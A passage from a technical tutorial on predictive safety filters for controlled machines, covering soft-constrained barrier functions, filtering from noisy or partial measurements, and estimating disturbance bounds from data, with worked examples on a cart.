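              x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i)
              u_i ∈ U
              c(x_i) ≤ −Δ_i + ξ_i,    ξ_i ≥ 0       i = 0, …, N−1
              h_f(x_N) ≤ ξ_N,         ξ_N ≥ 0
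```

The first change is the tightening Δ_i, which starts at Δ₀ = 0 and strictly increases with each planned step. Crossing the strip later incurs a penalty for the same violation plus a larger Δ_i, so the penalty is lower if the robot crosses early.

The second change is the terminal function h_f, a control barrier function with the opposite sign from the earlier description. It is zero or negative in the terminal safe set S_f and positive outside. From every state in a larger region D_f around S_f, some allowed action must lower h_f by a definite amount. If a plan cannot reach S_f within N steps, each new plan can then still end closer to it.

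The second problem filters the agent's proposal within the slack ξ* that the first one found:

```
minimise over u_i:    ‖u_RL − u₀‖

subject to    the same start, dynamics and action limits
              c(x_i) ≤ −Δ_i + ξ*_i                  i = 0, …, N−1
              h_f(x_N) ≤ ξ*_N
```

The machine applies u₀. When ξ* is zero, the scheme is an ordinary predictive safety filter with slightly tighter limits. When ξ* is positive, the agent may choose only actions that begin a plan with the least possible slack.

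h_f is built from the terminal ellipsoid described earlier, used at two sizes. S_f is the size at which the ellipsoid still satisfies the tightened state constraints. D_f is the larger size at which the terminal controller still respects the action limits, whether or not the states satisfy their constraints. With the gentle controller on the cart and a resting point 2 m before the wall, S_f could reach almost to the wall and D_f more than 4 m beyond it. For a nonlinear machine, both ellipsoids need a numerical check like the one for the racing car.

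### The theorem and why the slack decreases

Let S_PB be the set of states where h_PB is zero, and let γ_f be a level such that every state with h_f ≤ γ_f lies in D_f. The theorem concerns the region

```
D_PB = { x : h_PB(x) ≤ α_f γ_f }
```

Under the assumptions below, a machine that starts in S_PB stays there. One that starts elsewhere in D_PB converges to S_PB, and if it starts close to S_PB, it remains close. These properties make S_PB asymptotically stable. The original filter has a plan from every state in S_PB, so its guarantee holds again once the machine reaches S_PB.

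The proof shows that h_PB falls at every step outside S_PB. Shift the old plan by one step, as in the proof of recursive feasibility, and compare the slacks:

- The slack ξ₀ of the present state drops out of the sum.
- Each later slack moves one place forward, where the tightening is milder, and shrinks by Δ_(i+1) − Δ_i or to zero.
- If the old plan ended in S_f, the new last step stays in S_f and adds nothing. Some ξ_i with i < N was then positive, so the total falls.
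- If the old plan ended outside S_f, one more terminal action lowers h_f. The old final state now counts as an ordinary planned state, however, and may violate the state constraints by some amount, at most ĉ. The weight α_f has to outweigh this, which it does if α_f ≥ ĉ/ε_f, where ε_f is the smallest decrease of h_f over the states in D_f that violate the constraints.

The optimum at the next step can only be lower than the total for this shifted plan. The argument uses nothing about the old plan except its slacks, so it also covers the plan from the second problem, whatever the agent proposed. (The paper's formula for ĉ leaves out the tightening Δ_(N−1), which a designer should add to c.)

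The proof assumes that the model is exact and that no further disturbance arrives during recovery. The dynamics and constraints must be continuous, S_f must satisfy the constraints tightened by Δ_(N−1), and the set of legal states must be bounded, so the cart would need a second wall and a speed limit. The solver must also find the global minimum of the first problem, which is hard to ensure for a nonlinear system. The theorem does not bound the recovery time. In *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, Didier and Zeilinger (2024) recommend small increments in Δ_i, which keep S_PB large but also make the guaranteed decrease small.

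### The two simulated examples

Wabersich and Zeilinger first test the method on an unstable linear system with two state variables and one input, all limited to ±1. The horizon is 20 steps, Δ_i is 0.005·i and α_f is 1,000. The terminal ellipse S_f extends to about 0.9 in the first variable and 0.25 in the second, and D_f is about 17 times as large in every direction. Despite the small S_f and the extra tightening, S_PB covers almost the whole square of allowed states. All simulated trajectories that start on the edge of D_PB, far outside the square, converge to S_PB.

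In the second example, a car travelling at about 5 m/s has to stay within 2 m of a centre line and within 45 degrees of the line's direction. The model has four state variables and a time step of 0.05 s, and the filter plans 50 steps (2.5 s) ahead. The tightening is 0.004·i and α_f is 100,000. Simulations started from the extreme points of D_PB again all return to S_PB.

In both examples, the machine starts in an illegal state and then runs undisturbed, which is the case the theorem covers. The examples confirm the design procedure but don't test repeated large disturbances. The paper gives no computation times.

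### How much the recovery is worth

An obvious objection is that the machine may violate its constraints while it recovers. Zeilinger and colleagues distinguish limits that express a specification, which a machine can exceed for a short time, from limits set by physics or critical safety. A lane marking is an example of the first kind and a wall of the second. If the constraint is placed at the wall itself, a slack of 30 cm means that the controller predicts a crash. Softening a constraint of this kind makes sense only if the designer places it some distance in front of the physical limit, so that the machine has room to recover.

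For linear models, a filter can recover without violating the constraints. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) computes a robust control-invariant set inside the constraints and certifies only a scaled-down copy of it, for example at 90% of its size. The outer 10% serves as a recovery zone, from which the filter steers the state back by requiring the smallest scaled copy that contains the state to shrink at every step. In a simulation of a chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, the state started outside the smaller set and returned to it under random proposals. This method leaves a smaller certified set for normal operation, and its guarantee does not cover states beyond the larger set. The hardware test, on an electric motor, did not test recovery.

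The predictive barrier function's guarantee covers a larger region, but it also holds only inside D_PB. Outside D_PB, the optimisation still returns an action, but the slack is not guaranteed to fall. Increasing α_f enlarges D_PB, and the authors suggest setting α_f as high as the solver's numerical accuracy permits.

Didier and Zeilinger partly address the worry about continuing disturbances by proving that the scheme is input-to-state stable. Under persistent disturbances, the state converges to a neighbourhood of S_PB whose size depends on the size of the disturbances. This holds only if the disturbances are too small to push the state out of D_PB, and the proof doesn't quantify how small they must be or how large the neighbourhood is. For linear models, Zeilinger and colleagues combine the two approaches, using tube margins for disturbances up to the assumed bound and slack for larger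 ones. This is more sensible for a filter because slack remains an exception.

The second optimisation is the most serious practical obstacle. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that the slack problem depends only on the measured state, so a computer can solve it while the agent computes its proposed action, and that its solution is a feasible starting guess for the filter. This saves time only if the slack problem is fast to solve. Didier and Zeilinger measured both problems together at 21 ms for a linear pendulum with a ten-step horizon, well within its 100 ms time step. For a simulated miniature race car among nine obstacles, with a 50-step horizon, the two problems took 500 ms on average, far longer than the car's 20 ms time step. Didier and Zeilinger therefore replace h_PB with a neural network. The 2025 method requires a linear model, but it needs only small quadratic programs, and the one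 for the pendulum chain took 3.4 ms.

### What nonzero slack tells an operator

If a filter's margins cover the whole of W and it starts with zero slack, any slack that appears later means that at least one assumption behind recursive feasibility is false. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) lists disturbances, model-plant mismatch, and state estimation errors as the usual causes of infeasibility when a linear controller runs a nonlinear plant.

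In the cart example, the filter predicted a position of 6.61 m and a velocity of 2.23 m/s, but the logged measurements were 6.76 m and 2.53 m/s. Under the model, this difference means w = 0.3, which violates the assumed bound |w| ≤ 0.1. If the measurement is sound, one such entry is enough to show that the bound or the model is wrong. The operator should then re-estimate whichever is wrong from data before relying on the guarantee again, even if the slack returned to zero within two seconds and the cart touched nothing.

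Treating slack as a sign that the disturbance exceeded its bound requires an exact penalty or the two-stage scheme, because a quadratic penalty produces slack near every active constraint even when the disturbance stays within the bound. It also requires margins for W, because a barrier-function filter designed for a disturbance-free model can show slack after any small gust near the edge of S_PB.

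Zero slack does not show that the bound is right. If the same +0.3 gust had hit the cart at 1 m/s in the middle of the track, the slack would have been zero because the cart would have had room to spare. The logged prediction error shows that a disturbance exceeded the bound regardless of the cart's position, so it is a better alarm than slack.

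## Filtering from noisy and partial measurements

Every filter described so far plans from the machine's exact state. Real sensors are noisy and often measure only part of the state. The cart, for example, might have a position sensor but no speedometer. The software then has to estimate the rest, and a filter that treats the estimate as the true state loses its guarantee.

Suppose there are no disturbances and the estimate puts the cart at 5 m and 3 m/s. With N = 5, the filter returns −0.80 and plans a path that just reaches the wall. If the true speed is 3.1 m/s, the cart is at 7.7 m and 2.3 m/s one second later. Even with exact measurements and full braking from then on, its next two positions are 9.5 m and 10.3 m, the second of which is 30 cm past the wall. The tube margins do not cover the 0.1 m/s error in the estimate, because they are valid only if the first planned state matches the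 true state exactly.

### Observers and detectability

*Output feedback* means control from the measured outputs y instead of the full state x. It usually relies on an *observer*, an algorithm that runs a copy of the model alongside the machine and corrects it with each measurement. The classic form is the Luenberger observer:

```
x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + L (y − ŷ)
```

Here x̂ is the estimate, ŷ is the measurement the model predicts, and L sets how strongly a mismatch corrects the estimate.

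No choice of L helps if the measurements lack the necessary information. A system is *detectable* if any two trajectories with the same actions, disturbances and measurements converge to each other. The cart with only a speedometer is not detectable, because two carts moving at the same speed can stay one metre apart while producing identical readings. The cart is detectable with only a position sensor, because two successive positions determine its speed.

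Give the cart a position sensor with an error n of at most 1 cm, and keep the disturbance bound |w| ≤ 0.1. The gain L = (2, 1) removes any initial error in two steps. After that, the errors depend only on the last two disturbances and the last two sensor errors:

```
position error = 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ − 2n₁ + n₂
speed error    =    w₁ + 0.5w₂ −  n₁ + n₂
```

The position error is therefore at most 13 cm and the speed error at most 0.17 m/s. The position error is larger than the sensor's error because this observer predicts the present state from readings up to the previous second. A slower observer with L = (1, 0.25) amplifies sensor noise by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3, but gusts can push its position estimate off by 40 cm instead of 10 cm. The slower observer has the smaller position error only if the sensor noise exceeds 20 cm.

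### Three bounds on the estimation error

The robust output-feedback filter by Brunke and colleagues extends this calculation to nonlinear systems. It uses the estimation theory from *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2021), but replaces that paper's control objective with the usual safety filter objective.

The filter keeps an estimate x̂ together with a number ē that bounds the estimation error. A function V_o(x̂, x) measures that error, much as V measured the distance from a plan in the nonlinear tube. The vector w now contains both process disturbances and sensor noise, and its size never exceeds w̄. At each step the software computes up to three bounds. The first two are

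```
offline:   ē⁺ = ρ_o ē + σ_o(w̄)
online:    ē⁺ = ρ_d ē + σ_w(w̄ + ‖ŵ‖) + σ_y(‖ŷ − y‖)
```

The contraction rates ρ_o and ρ_d are below 1. Each σ is an increasing function, zero at zero, that the designer computes in advance.

The offline bound does not use the measurements and assumes the worst disturbance at every step. The online bound uses the latest measurement. Its ŵ is the disturbance that would explain the observer's correction, so the bound is small when the model and the data agree. It still includes w̄, because the real disturbance may point the opposite way from ŵ. Even if the model and the data match perfectly at every step, the online bound converges to σ_w(w̄)/(1 − ρ_d), so it helps only if that limit is below the offline one. Köhler and colleagues prove that older measurements cannot tighten the online bound if the same function V serves for both the observer and the detectability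 condition, as Brunke and colleagues assume.

The third bound comes from a *moving-horizon estimator*, which is roughly MPC run backwards in time. Instead of correcting one running estimate, it searches for the trajectory over the last M steps that makes the error bound smallest:

```
minimise   Σ ρ_d^(j−1) [ σ_w(w̄ + ‖ŵ_j‖) + σ_y(‖ŷ_j − y_j‖) ]      (j = 1, …, M steps ago)
           + ρ_d^M [ ē_old + σ_d(‖new starting point − old estimate‖) ]
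```

The sum penalises disturbances and mismatches with the data, with less weight on older ones. The last line carries over the bound from M steps ago and penalises revising the old estimate. The new estimate is the final state of the minimising trajectory, and the minimum value is its error bound. Any trajectory that satisfies the model gives a valid bound, so if the optimiser stops early, the bound is looser but still valid.

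The filter uses the smallest of the three bounds and the corresponding estimate. This choice also supports recursive feasibility. Future measurements are unavailable during planning, so the filter predicts future bounds with an offline-type recursion. Later measurements can only lower the bound below that prediction.

However, the estimator's result may differ from the previous estimate by more than the plan's margins allow. Köhler and colleagues therefore accept it only if both the jump and the new bound stay within what the observer guarantees, and otherwise take one ordinary observer step. Brunke and colleagues assume that the result always passes this test to simplify their presentation, but note that an implementation must check it at every step.

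### Keeping the plan, the estimate and the true state together

The filter now has to account for two gaps, one between the true state and the estimate and one between the estimate and the plan. The second arises because each observer correction shifts the estimate in a way the plan did not predict. A second number s̄ bounds it, and over the horizon the two bounds evolve as

```
ē_(i+1) = ρ_o ē_i + σ_o(w̄)                  (true state to estimate)
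s̄_(i+1) = ρ_s s̄_i + σ_e(ē_i) + σ_s(w̄)       (estimate to plan)
```

The bound ē_i on the estimation error affects the bound s̄_i on the distance between the estimate and the planned state, because a larger estimation error causes larger corrections. The machine applies a tracking action π(x̂, x̄₀, ū₀), which steers the estimate x̂ towards the planned state x̄₀. The constraints must hold for every estimate within s̄_i of the planned state and every true state within ē_i of that estimate. State limits therefore need both margins. Action limits need only s̄_i directly, because π is computed from the estimate.

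As published, the filter by Brunke and colleagues predicts ē with ρ_d instead of ρ_o. In their example, ρ_d is larger than ρ_o, so this only makes the filter more cautious, but the predicted bound could be too small on a machine where ρ_d is smaller.

On the cart, the second gap takes up more of the motor's range than the first. The measured position can differ from the predicted one by up to 14 cm, 13 cm from estimation error and 1 cm from sensor error. With L = (2, 1), the correction then shifts the estimate by up to 28 cm and 0.14 m/s. Countering the last two such shifts with K = (−1, −1.5) takes up to 0.49 + 0.35 = 0.84 m/s² of the motor's range.

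| Sensors | Position error | Speed error | Motor range reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position and speed | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Exact position only | 0.10 m | 0.15 m/s | 0.60 |
| Position to within 1 cm | 0.13 m | 0.17 m/s | 0.84 |

These reserves are larger than necessary because the calculation treats successive corrections as independent, even though they share gusts and sensor errors, which partly cancel. Tracking both gaps together along one fixed plan gives 0.35 and 0.59 in the last two rows. Köhler and colleagues likewise note that, for linear systems, one combined error set is less conservative than two separate ones.

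### The theorem and its two versions

The safety theorem requires a detectable system, an observer and a tracking controller with the contraction properties above, disturbances within w̄, a correct initial error bound ē₀, and a solution to the optimization problem at the first step. The terminal set contains triples (x̄, ē, s̄), so a plan must end in an acceptable state with acceptable error bounds.

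The weaker version only requires the terminal controller to keep the true state and action within their constraints when starting from any triple in the set. The filter then satisfies all constraints at every step, but it may need the shrinking-horizon fallback. The stronger version also requires the set to be invariant for the whole triple, so the filter never needs the fallback.

Like the proof for fixed-width tubes, the proof of the stronger version reuses the old plan. The margins still suffice because the next estimate is within s̄₁ of the planned state x̄₁ and the next error bound is at most ē₁.

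A simple terminal set imposes fixed maximum values on ē and s̄. Köhler and colleagues suggest using the long-run limits of the two recursions as these values. However, a filter that starts with a larger error would need a slightly higher maximum, because its predicted bound approaches the limit from above without reaching it.

### One simulated trajectory

Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated mass attached to a nonlinear spring and a damper. The sensor measured only position. Position had to stay within ±0.85, speed within ±2 and force within ±6. Two disturbances affected the motion and one affected the sensor, each at most 0.01 in size. The filter planned 40 steps of 0.25 s, and the moving-horizon estimator used a window of 10 steps. The run lasted 60 steps, or 15 s.

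The mass started at 0.79, moving towards the nearby limit at 0.7. An unfiltered sinusoidal input immediately pushed it past the limit. With the filter, the trajectory stayed within all limits and came close to the boundary.

The contraction rates were ρ_d = 0.74, ρ_o = 0.67 and ρ_s = 0.78, and σ_o(a) was 2.25a. Repeating the offline recursion for ever gives

```
ē_max = σ_o(w̄) / (1 − ρ_o) = 2.25 × 0.01 / 0.33 ≈ 0.068
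```

if w̄ is the largest single component of w (the infinity norm). With the Euclidean norm, w̄ is √3 × 0.01 = 0.0173 and the limit is 0.118. The paper defines the disturbance set with the infinity norm but does not say which norm applies to w̄. Either limit is a value of V_o, not a distance, so it does not directly give the margin in position. Starting from zero, the bound covers about 96% of the way to its limit in eight steps.

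This run is consistent with the theorem but is weak evidence of how the filter would perform on a real machine. A single run without violations is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate as high as 95%. The published plot shows the estimated state, not the true one. The simulation began with zero estimation error, so it did not test recovery from a bad initial estimate, and the sinusoid did not adapt to the filter as a learning agent would. The example also has no comparison with a filter that ignores estimation error and no count of how often each of the three bounds was the smallest, so it is unclear whether the extra margins or the online estimates mattered.

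### Worst-case or probabilistic estimates

The filter above assumes that sensor errors never exceed a fixed bound, but real sensors occasionally produce outliers. A bound wide enough for every outlier makes the filter very cautious, while outliers will sometimes exceed a narrower one. Set-membership estimation keeps all states that are consistent with the model, the bound and the data. Köhler and colleagues warn that a single outlier can leave this set empty, whereas their detectability-based bounds are less fragile. Set-membership estimation can give tighter bounds than the detectability-based approach, but in their nonlinear version the guarantee requires solving a nonconvex problem to global optimality.

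A probabilistic estimate accepts a small chance of error, which a designer can easily understate. Wan, Xie and colleagues point out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) that thirteen independent 95% intervals, one per state variable, contain the whole state only 51% of the time. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of steps, and a filter that runs 20 times a second takes 72,000 steps in an hour. If the designer adds up the chances for each step and wants the total chance of a wrong bound to stay below 1%, each step can contribute only about 1 in 7 million. For a Gaussian error in one variable, that widens the interval from ±2.6 standard deviations, which would be enough for a single step, to ±5.3.

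Two filters from 2026 take a probabilistic approach, using control barrier functions instead of MPC. In *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026) estimate the state of a linear system with a Kalman filter, an observer that computes its gain from the noise statistics. They first find a distance γ that the estimation error has probability at most σ of exceeding during the run, then move the safety boundary inwards to allow for γ. The chance that the true state becomes unsafe is then at most σ plus the chance that the estimate crosses the new boundary.

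The bound on the second probability weakens quickly as runs get longer. If the barrier condition has a decay parameter of 0.99 and compensates only for the average effect of the estimate's random jumps, the bound reaches 63% after 100 steps, even from the safest starting state. A stricter barrier condition slows this growth but requires more intervention.

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, drop the Gaussian assumption and use conformal prediction to bound the estimation error. For calibration, they run the system many times with the true state available, record the largest estimation error in each run, and sort these values. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest value bounds the error at every sampling time of a new run with probability at least 95%. A Hamilton-Jacobi computation then builds this bound into the barrier function, which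 limits the method, as usual, to systems with few state variables.

The 95% is an average over runs, so the error may exceed the bound more often in one part of the workspace. The 95% also holds only if the new run comes from the same closed loop as the calibration runs. A learning agent breaks this condition whenever its policy changes the states the machine visits. Wan and colleagues make the same objection to conformal bounds calibrated on one closed loop.

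### Limited motors and partly unobservable states

Two other filters from 2026 also use barrier functions rather than MPC. Both keep worst-case bounds, but they address different problems. van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) ensure that a safe action exists despite motor limits in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*. Their method simulates a fixed backup controller from the estimated state and places a tube around the simulated trajectory. If the whole tube is safe and ends in a backup set, the backup controller keeps the true state safe. They suggest placing that set where estimation works well, such as an area with many visual features for a camera.

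The first method of van Wijk and colleagues simulates the future without any measurements, so its general bound on the tube's radius grows exponentially. At a growth rate of 1 per second, the bound after three seconds is 20 times the present estimation error. The filter by Brunke and colleagues avoids this growth by relying on future corrections, which keep the error bounded. The theory of van Wijk and colleagues also leaves out process disturbances, so its guarantee does not cover gusts.

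Sometimes the filter needs only some of the information in the state. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, estimate only the combination of state variables that appears in the safety condition. For a continuous-time cart, one such condition is u ≤ 10 − p − 2v, so an estimate of p + 2v is enough. For linear systems, they show when an observer for such a combination exists, even if the full state is unobservable. They also need only a one-sided error bound. In the cart example, underestimating p + 2v is dangerous, but overestimating it only causes extra braking. A predictive filter has fewer opportunities to use this shortcut because its plan must start from a complete state.

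### When different states look alike

Some measurements leave an ambiguity that no estimator can resolve. Suppose the position sensor has produced only one reading, 5 m, and the cart's speed could be 1 or 3 m/s. Accelerating at +1 is safe at 1 m/s but leads to a collision at 3 m/s. A filter that allows +1 in 90% of cases at 1 m/s must also allow it in 90% of cases at 3 m/s, because it receives the same input at both speeds.

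Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Let β be the chance that the filter rejects an action that is safe in the first state, and α the chance that it admits an unsafe one in the second. Let δ measure how well the observations distinguish the two states, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

```
α + β + δ ≥ 1
```

If δ is 0.3 and the filter rejects the safe action only 10% of the time, it must admit the unsafe one at least 60% of the time. This result comes from a theory of runtime gates, not from MPC, but it also applies to predictive filters. More readings can raise δ, as a second position reading does for the cart, unless the two states produce the same readings under every action.

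Safe operation is still possible if the designer proves in advance that the dangerous state never occurs, if the filter allows only actions that are safe in both states, or if a separately certified fallback takes over. As an example of the second approach, braking at −0.80 or harder at 5 m is safe at both speeds. Robust output-feedback filters also take this approach when they require a plan to be safe for every state within the error bound.

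### How the error bound can be wrong

The guarantee depends on the initial bound ē₀, and setting it to zero, as in the simulation, is the riskiest choice. If the bound is too small and everything else is correct, the shortfall in the mass-spring-damper example is multiplied by at most 0.74 at each step, so it falls below a tenth of its original size within eight steps, or two seconds. The constraints are not guaranteed to hold during that time. Where possible, the machine should therefore wait in a safe resting state until the observer has settled, which takes two readings for the cart with L = (2, 1).

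Perception errors often persist from one measurement to the next. A low sun may shift a camera's position estimates by 10 cm for minutes. Averaging 25 readings with independent errors of 10 cm reduces the typical error to 2 cm, but leaves a constant 10 cm shift unchanged. The filter by Zhao and colleagues assumes independent noise, so its reported uncertainty would shrink while the real error stayed the same. A worst-case bound of at least 10 cm covers the constant shift, because it allows any sequence of errors within the bound.

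Delay is dangerous when the cart is moving towards the wall, because the cart is closer to the wall than the reading indicates. At 3 m/s, a 0.1 s delay produces a 30 cm error. If the delay is known, the software can estimate the current state from the old measurement and the actions applied since, but error from disturbances accumulates over the delay. One additional second of delay raises the cart's position error bound from 13 to 35 cm and its speed error bound from 0.17 to 0.27 m/s.

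The agent may choose its actions from camera images while the filter works from a state estimate. Wan and colleagues prove that a sound filter remains sound even then, whatever information the agent has, as long as the agent cannot bypass the filter and the error bound holds for every action sequence the agent might choose. An agent that steers into fog or glare could violate the second condition. The filter must also not relax its checks when the agent reports high confidence, because an agent that is confident but wrong could then bypass them.

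A mismatch between the agent's images and the filter's state estimate affects performance. If the images show a gap that the estimate does not resolve, the filter keeps rejecting safe actions. If the estimator uses the same camera as the agent, one misleading image can cause both an unsafe proposal and an error in the estimate used to check it. An independent sensor for the filter, such as a wheel encoder or a laser rangefinder, makes it less likely that both errors occur together.

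## Estimating the disturbance bound from data

All these filters depend on the disturbance bound W, and so far the designer has simply supplied it. In practice, designers usually start with a cautious figure from physics or experience and then try to tighten it with data from the machine. They work from the *residual*, the observed next state minus the model's prediction:

```
r = x⁺ − f(x, u)
```

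On the cart, the speed component of the residual, v⁺ − v − u, equals w if the sensors are exact, but also includes measurement error if they are noisy. The simplest approach uses one bound for the whole state space, even if the model is less accurate in some regions than in others.

### The value and the risk of a tighter bound

With K = (−1, −1.5), the cart's margins are all proportional to the bound, so lowering the bound from 0.10 to 0.05 halves them. At p = 5 and v = 3, where the filter found no plan, the planned cart may now brake at 1, then 0.9, then 0.85 m/s², and must stay at or before 9.95 m. The position after three seconds gives the tightest condition:

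```
12.225 + 2.5u₀ ≤ 9.95     so     u₀ ≤ −0.91
```

The table gives the returned actions for N = 6 and a proposal of +1, next to the mildest action that any controller could safely take:

| State | Bound | Filter returns | Mildest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m, 3 m/s | 0.10 | −0.77 | −0.66 |
| 4 m, 3 m/s | 0.05 | −0.60 | −0.54 |
| 5 m, 3 m/s | 0.10 | no solution | −0.98 |
| 5 m, 3 m/s | 0.05 | −0.91 | −0.89 |

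But if gusts can still reach 0.10, −0.91 is too mild. Under a steady gust of that size, the cart is at 7.6 m and moving at 2.19 m/s after one second, and even with full braking from then on, it goes almost 18 cm past the wall. Full braking from the start would have been safe, as shown earlier.

### Why the largest residual is too small

An obvious estimate of the disturbance bound is the largest residual observed so far. This estimate can't exceed the true bound, and it equals the true bound only if the worst disturbance has already occurred.

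Suppose the residuals are independent and come from one continuous distribution. Among n past and m future residuals, each is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the future ones exceed the old maximum is therefore

```
m / (n + m)
```

After 100 seconds of data, the disturbance on the cart has about a 1% chance of exceeding its previous maximum in the next second, a 50% chance in the next 100 seconds and a 97% chance in the next hour.

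How far the true bound exceeds the largest observed residual depends on the distribution of w. If w is uniform between −0.1 and +0.1, the largest of 100 residual magnitudes is on average about 1% below the bound. But a gust that occurs once in 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 steps, and its strength cannot be inferred from data that do not include it. A guarantee against every disturbance therefore needs an outer bound from another source, such as physics.

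### Scaling a known set to the residuals

Gao and colleagues, whose scaled tubes appeared earlier, assume that the designer has such an outer bound and use data to find a smaller set inside it. Their procedure is:

1. Write the conservative set as Vw ≤ 1, with one row of V for each face.
2. Give each face its own scale θ_j and let the whole set shift by y, so that the learned set is Vw ≤ θ + Vy.
3. Find the scales and the shift with a linear program:

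```
minimise     θ₁ + … + θ_m + ρ
subject to   V r ≤ θ + V y          for every residual r
             V y ≤ 1 − ρ
             0 ≤ θ_j ≤ ρ ≤ 1        for every face j
```

4. After each step, solve a similar program that requires the new set to contain the old set and the latest residual.

The last two constraints keep the learned set inside the conservative one, because θ + Vy is at most ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1. The sum in the objective is a proxy for the volume of the set, which is hard to compute. The software can discard old residuals because the old set already contains them. This keeps the optimization program from growing over time.

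For the cart, with an outer bound of ±0.1 and residuals ranging from −0.02 to +0.05, the estimated disturbance interval is exactly [−0.02, +0.05]. Both scales are 0.35 and the shift is 0.015.

The guarantee requires independent disturbances from one distribution, exact state measurements and a correct linear model. It has two levels of probability. With confidence 1 − δ, the learned set misses a new disturbance with probability at most ε, provided that

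```
number of residuals ≥ (1.58/ε) · (n_x + n_v + ln(1/δ))
```

where n_x is the number of state variables and n_v the number of faces. For an interval in one dimension, with ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this requires 949 residuals. An exact calculation for an interval requires only 473, so the general formula is cautious.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated platoon in which one vehicle follows another. With 30 initial residuals, the learned set was much smaller than the conservative one, and the controller found plans from more states. They chose two starting states from which the conventional scaled tube had no plan, and the learned version satisfied the constraints from both. They then ran 100 simulations for each of three larger data sets, starting at the edge of the feasible region:

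| Initial residuals | Guaranteed ε at δ = 5% | Starting relative speed | Feasible runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.4% | 6.68 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 6.58 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.17% | 6.45 | 100% |

The starting speed falls as the data grow, which is consistent with the learned set expanding towards the true one. The runs also did much better than the theorem's guarantee, which at ε = 1.7% is only a 17% chance that 100 successive disturbances all stay inside the learned set. The method took 0.24 s per step on average, compared with 0.03 s for the conventional tube.

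The independence assumption is doubtful in this application. The disturbance includes the leading vehicle's acceleration, and a driver who starts to brake usually keeps braking for several steps.

### Ruling out inconsistent parameters

Part of a residual can be a repeatable error, such as the effect of a wrongly measured mass. Zhong, del Rio-Chanona and Petsagkourakis (2025), in *Data-Driven Koopman MPC Using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes*, give this part a worst-case tube and the random part a probabilistic one. Set-membership estimation goes further and narrows down the parameters that cause the repeatable error. It starts with a set Θ₀ of possible parameters θ and, after every step, keeps only those for which the remaining error is a possible disturbance:

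```
x⁺ − A(θ)x − B(θ)u ∈ W
```

For example, suppose the cart's motor has an unknown gain b between 0.8 and 1.2, so that v⁺ = v + bu + w, with |w| ≤ 0.05. At full braking the speed falls by 0.92 m/s, so b lies between 0.87 and 0.97. At full acceleration it then rises by 0.98 m/s, so b lies between 0.93 and 1.03. Together, the two steps narrow b to between 0.93 and 0.97. A gentle action of 0.1 would have revealed almost nothing, because it determines b only to within ±0.5.

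With many parameters, exact intersections can gain more and more faces. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) therefore uses a polytope with fixed face directions and solves linear programs at each step to reposition the faces based on the latest measurements.

If Θ₀ contains the true parameters and every disturbance lies in W, this method never discards the true parameters. This guarantee holds with certainty for any amount of data and doesn't require independent disturbances. Proofs of how fast the set shrinks, however, do use assumptions about randomness. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (2023) gave what it describes as the first finite-sample convergence rates for dynamical systems, covering disturbances that fill a box. Xu and Li (2024) extended these rates to other convex shapes in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set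 Membership Estimation for Linear Systems*.

The method's weakness is that W must be correct beforehand. Suppose the true gain b is 0.95 and a gust of 0.08 hits during the braking step. The speed falls by 0.87 m/s, and the method gives a range for b of 0.82 to 0.92, which excludes the true value. The designer learns that an assumption was false only if a later step contradicts this range and leaves the set of possible values empty.

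*Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to nonlinear models built from known functions with unknown coefficients. This method also needs a disturbance bound, which the paper suggests obtaining from sensor specifications, experience or statistical quantiles. However, disturbances exceed a quantile some of the time by definition, so a quantile bound cannot support a guarantee that always holds.

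### Parameter sets that hold with high probability

The initial set Θ₀ is another assumption that may be hard to justify. Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, construct it from data, using regularised least squares instead of set-membership estimation:

1. Run the machine with a small random signal added to its actions.
2. Fit A and B to the data, with a penalty on large parameter values.
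3. Compute an error radius around the estimate and enclose it in a box.
4. Intersect each new box with the previous set, and build the tube for all remaining parameters.

After a burn-in period whose length can be computed, all the boxes contain the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ. The radius shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

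The method doesn't need a predefined Θ₀, but it still requires a known disturbance bound. It also assumes that disturbances are independent, with zero mean and at least a known minimum variance. The formula for the radius includes the size of the true parameters, so the designer also needs an upper bound on that size.

The random signal must continue during operation, and the optimiser reserves part of the action range for it. An exploring agent could provide a similar signal in a filter, but only if its exploration doesn't fade as training proceeds. Lei and colleagues simulated an unstable system with two state variables, an action limit of 2 and random signals of up to 0.1. The published trajectory stays within the limits, but one example is weak evidence about the failure rate.

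### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the bound by ranking residuals. Shi and Jones (2025), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations*, use the following version:

1. Run the machine for n steps under any controller.
2. For each state variable, record the absolute residuals and sort them.
3. Choose a miss rate δ and take the residual with rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
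4. Form a box from these values and intersect it with the conservative set W.

With 99 residuals and δ = 1%, the rank is 99, so the bound is the largest residual. With fewer residuals, the rank exceeds the number of residuals and the method uses W instead.

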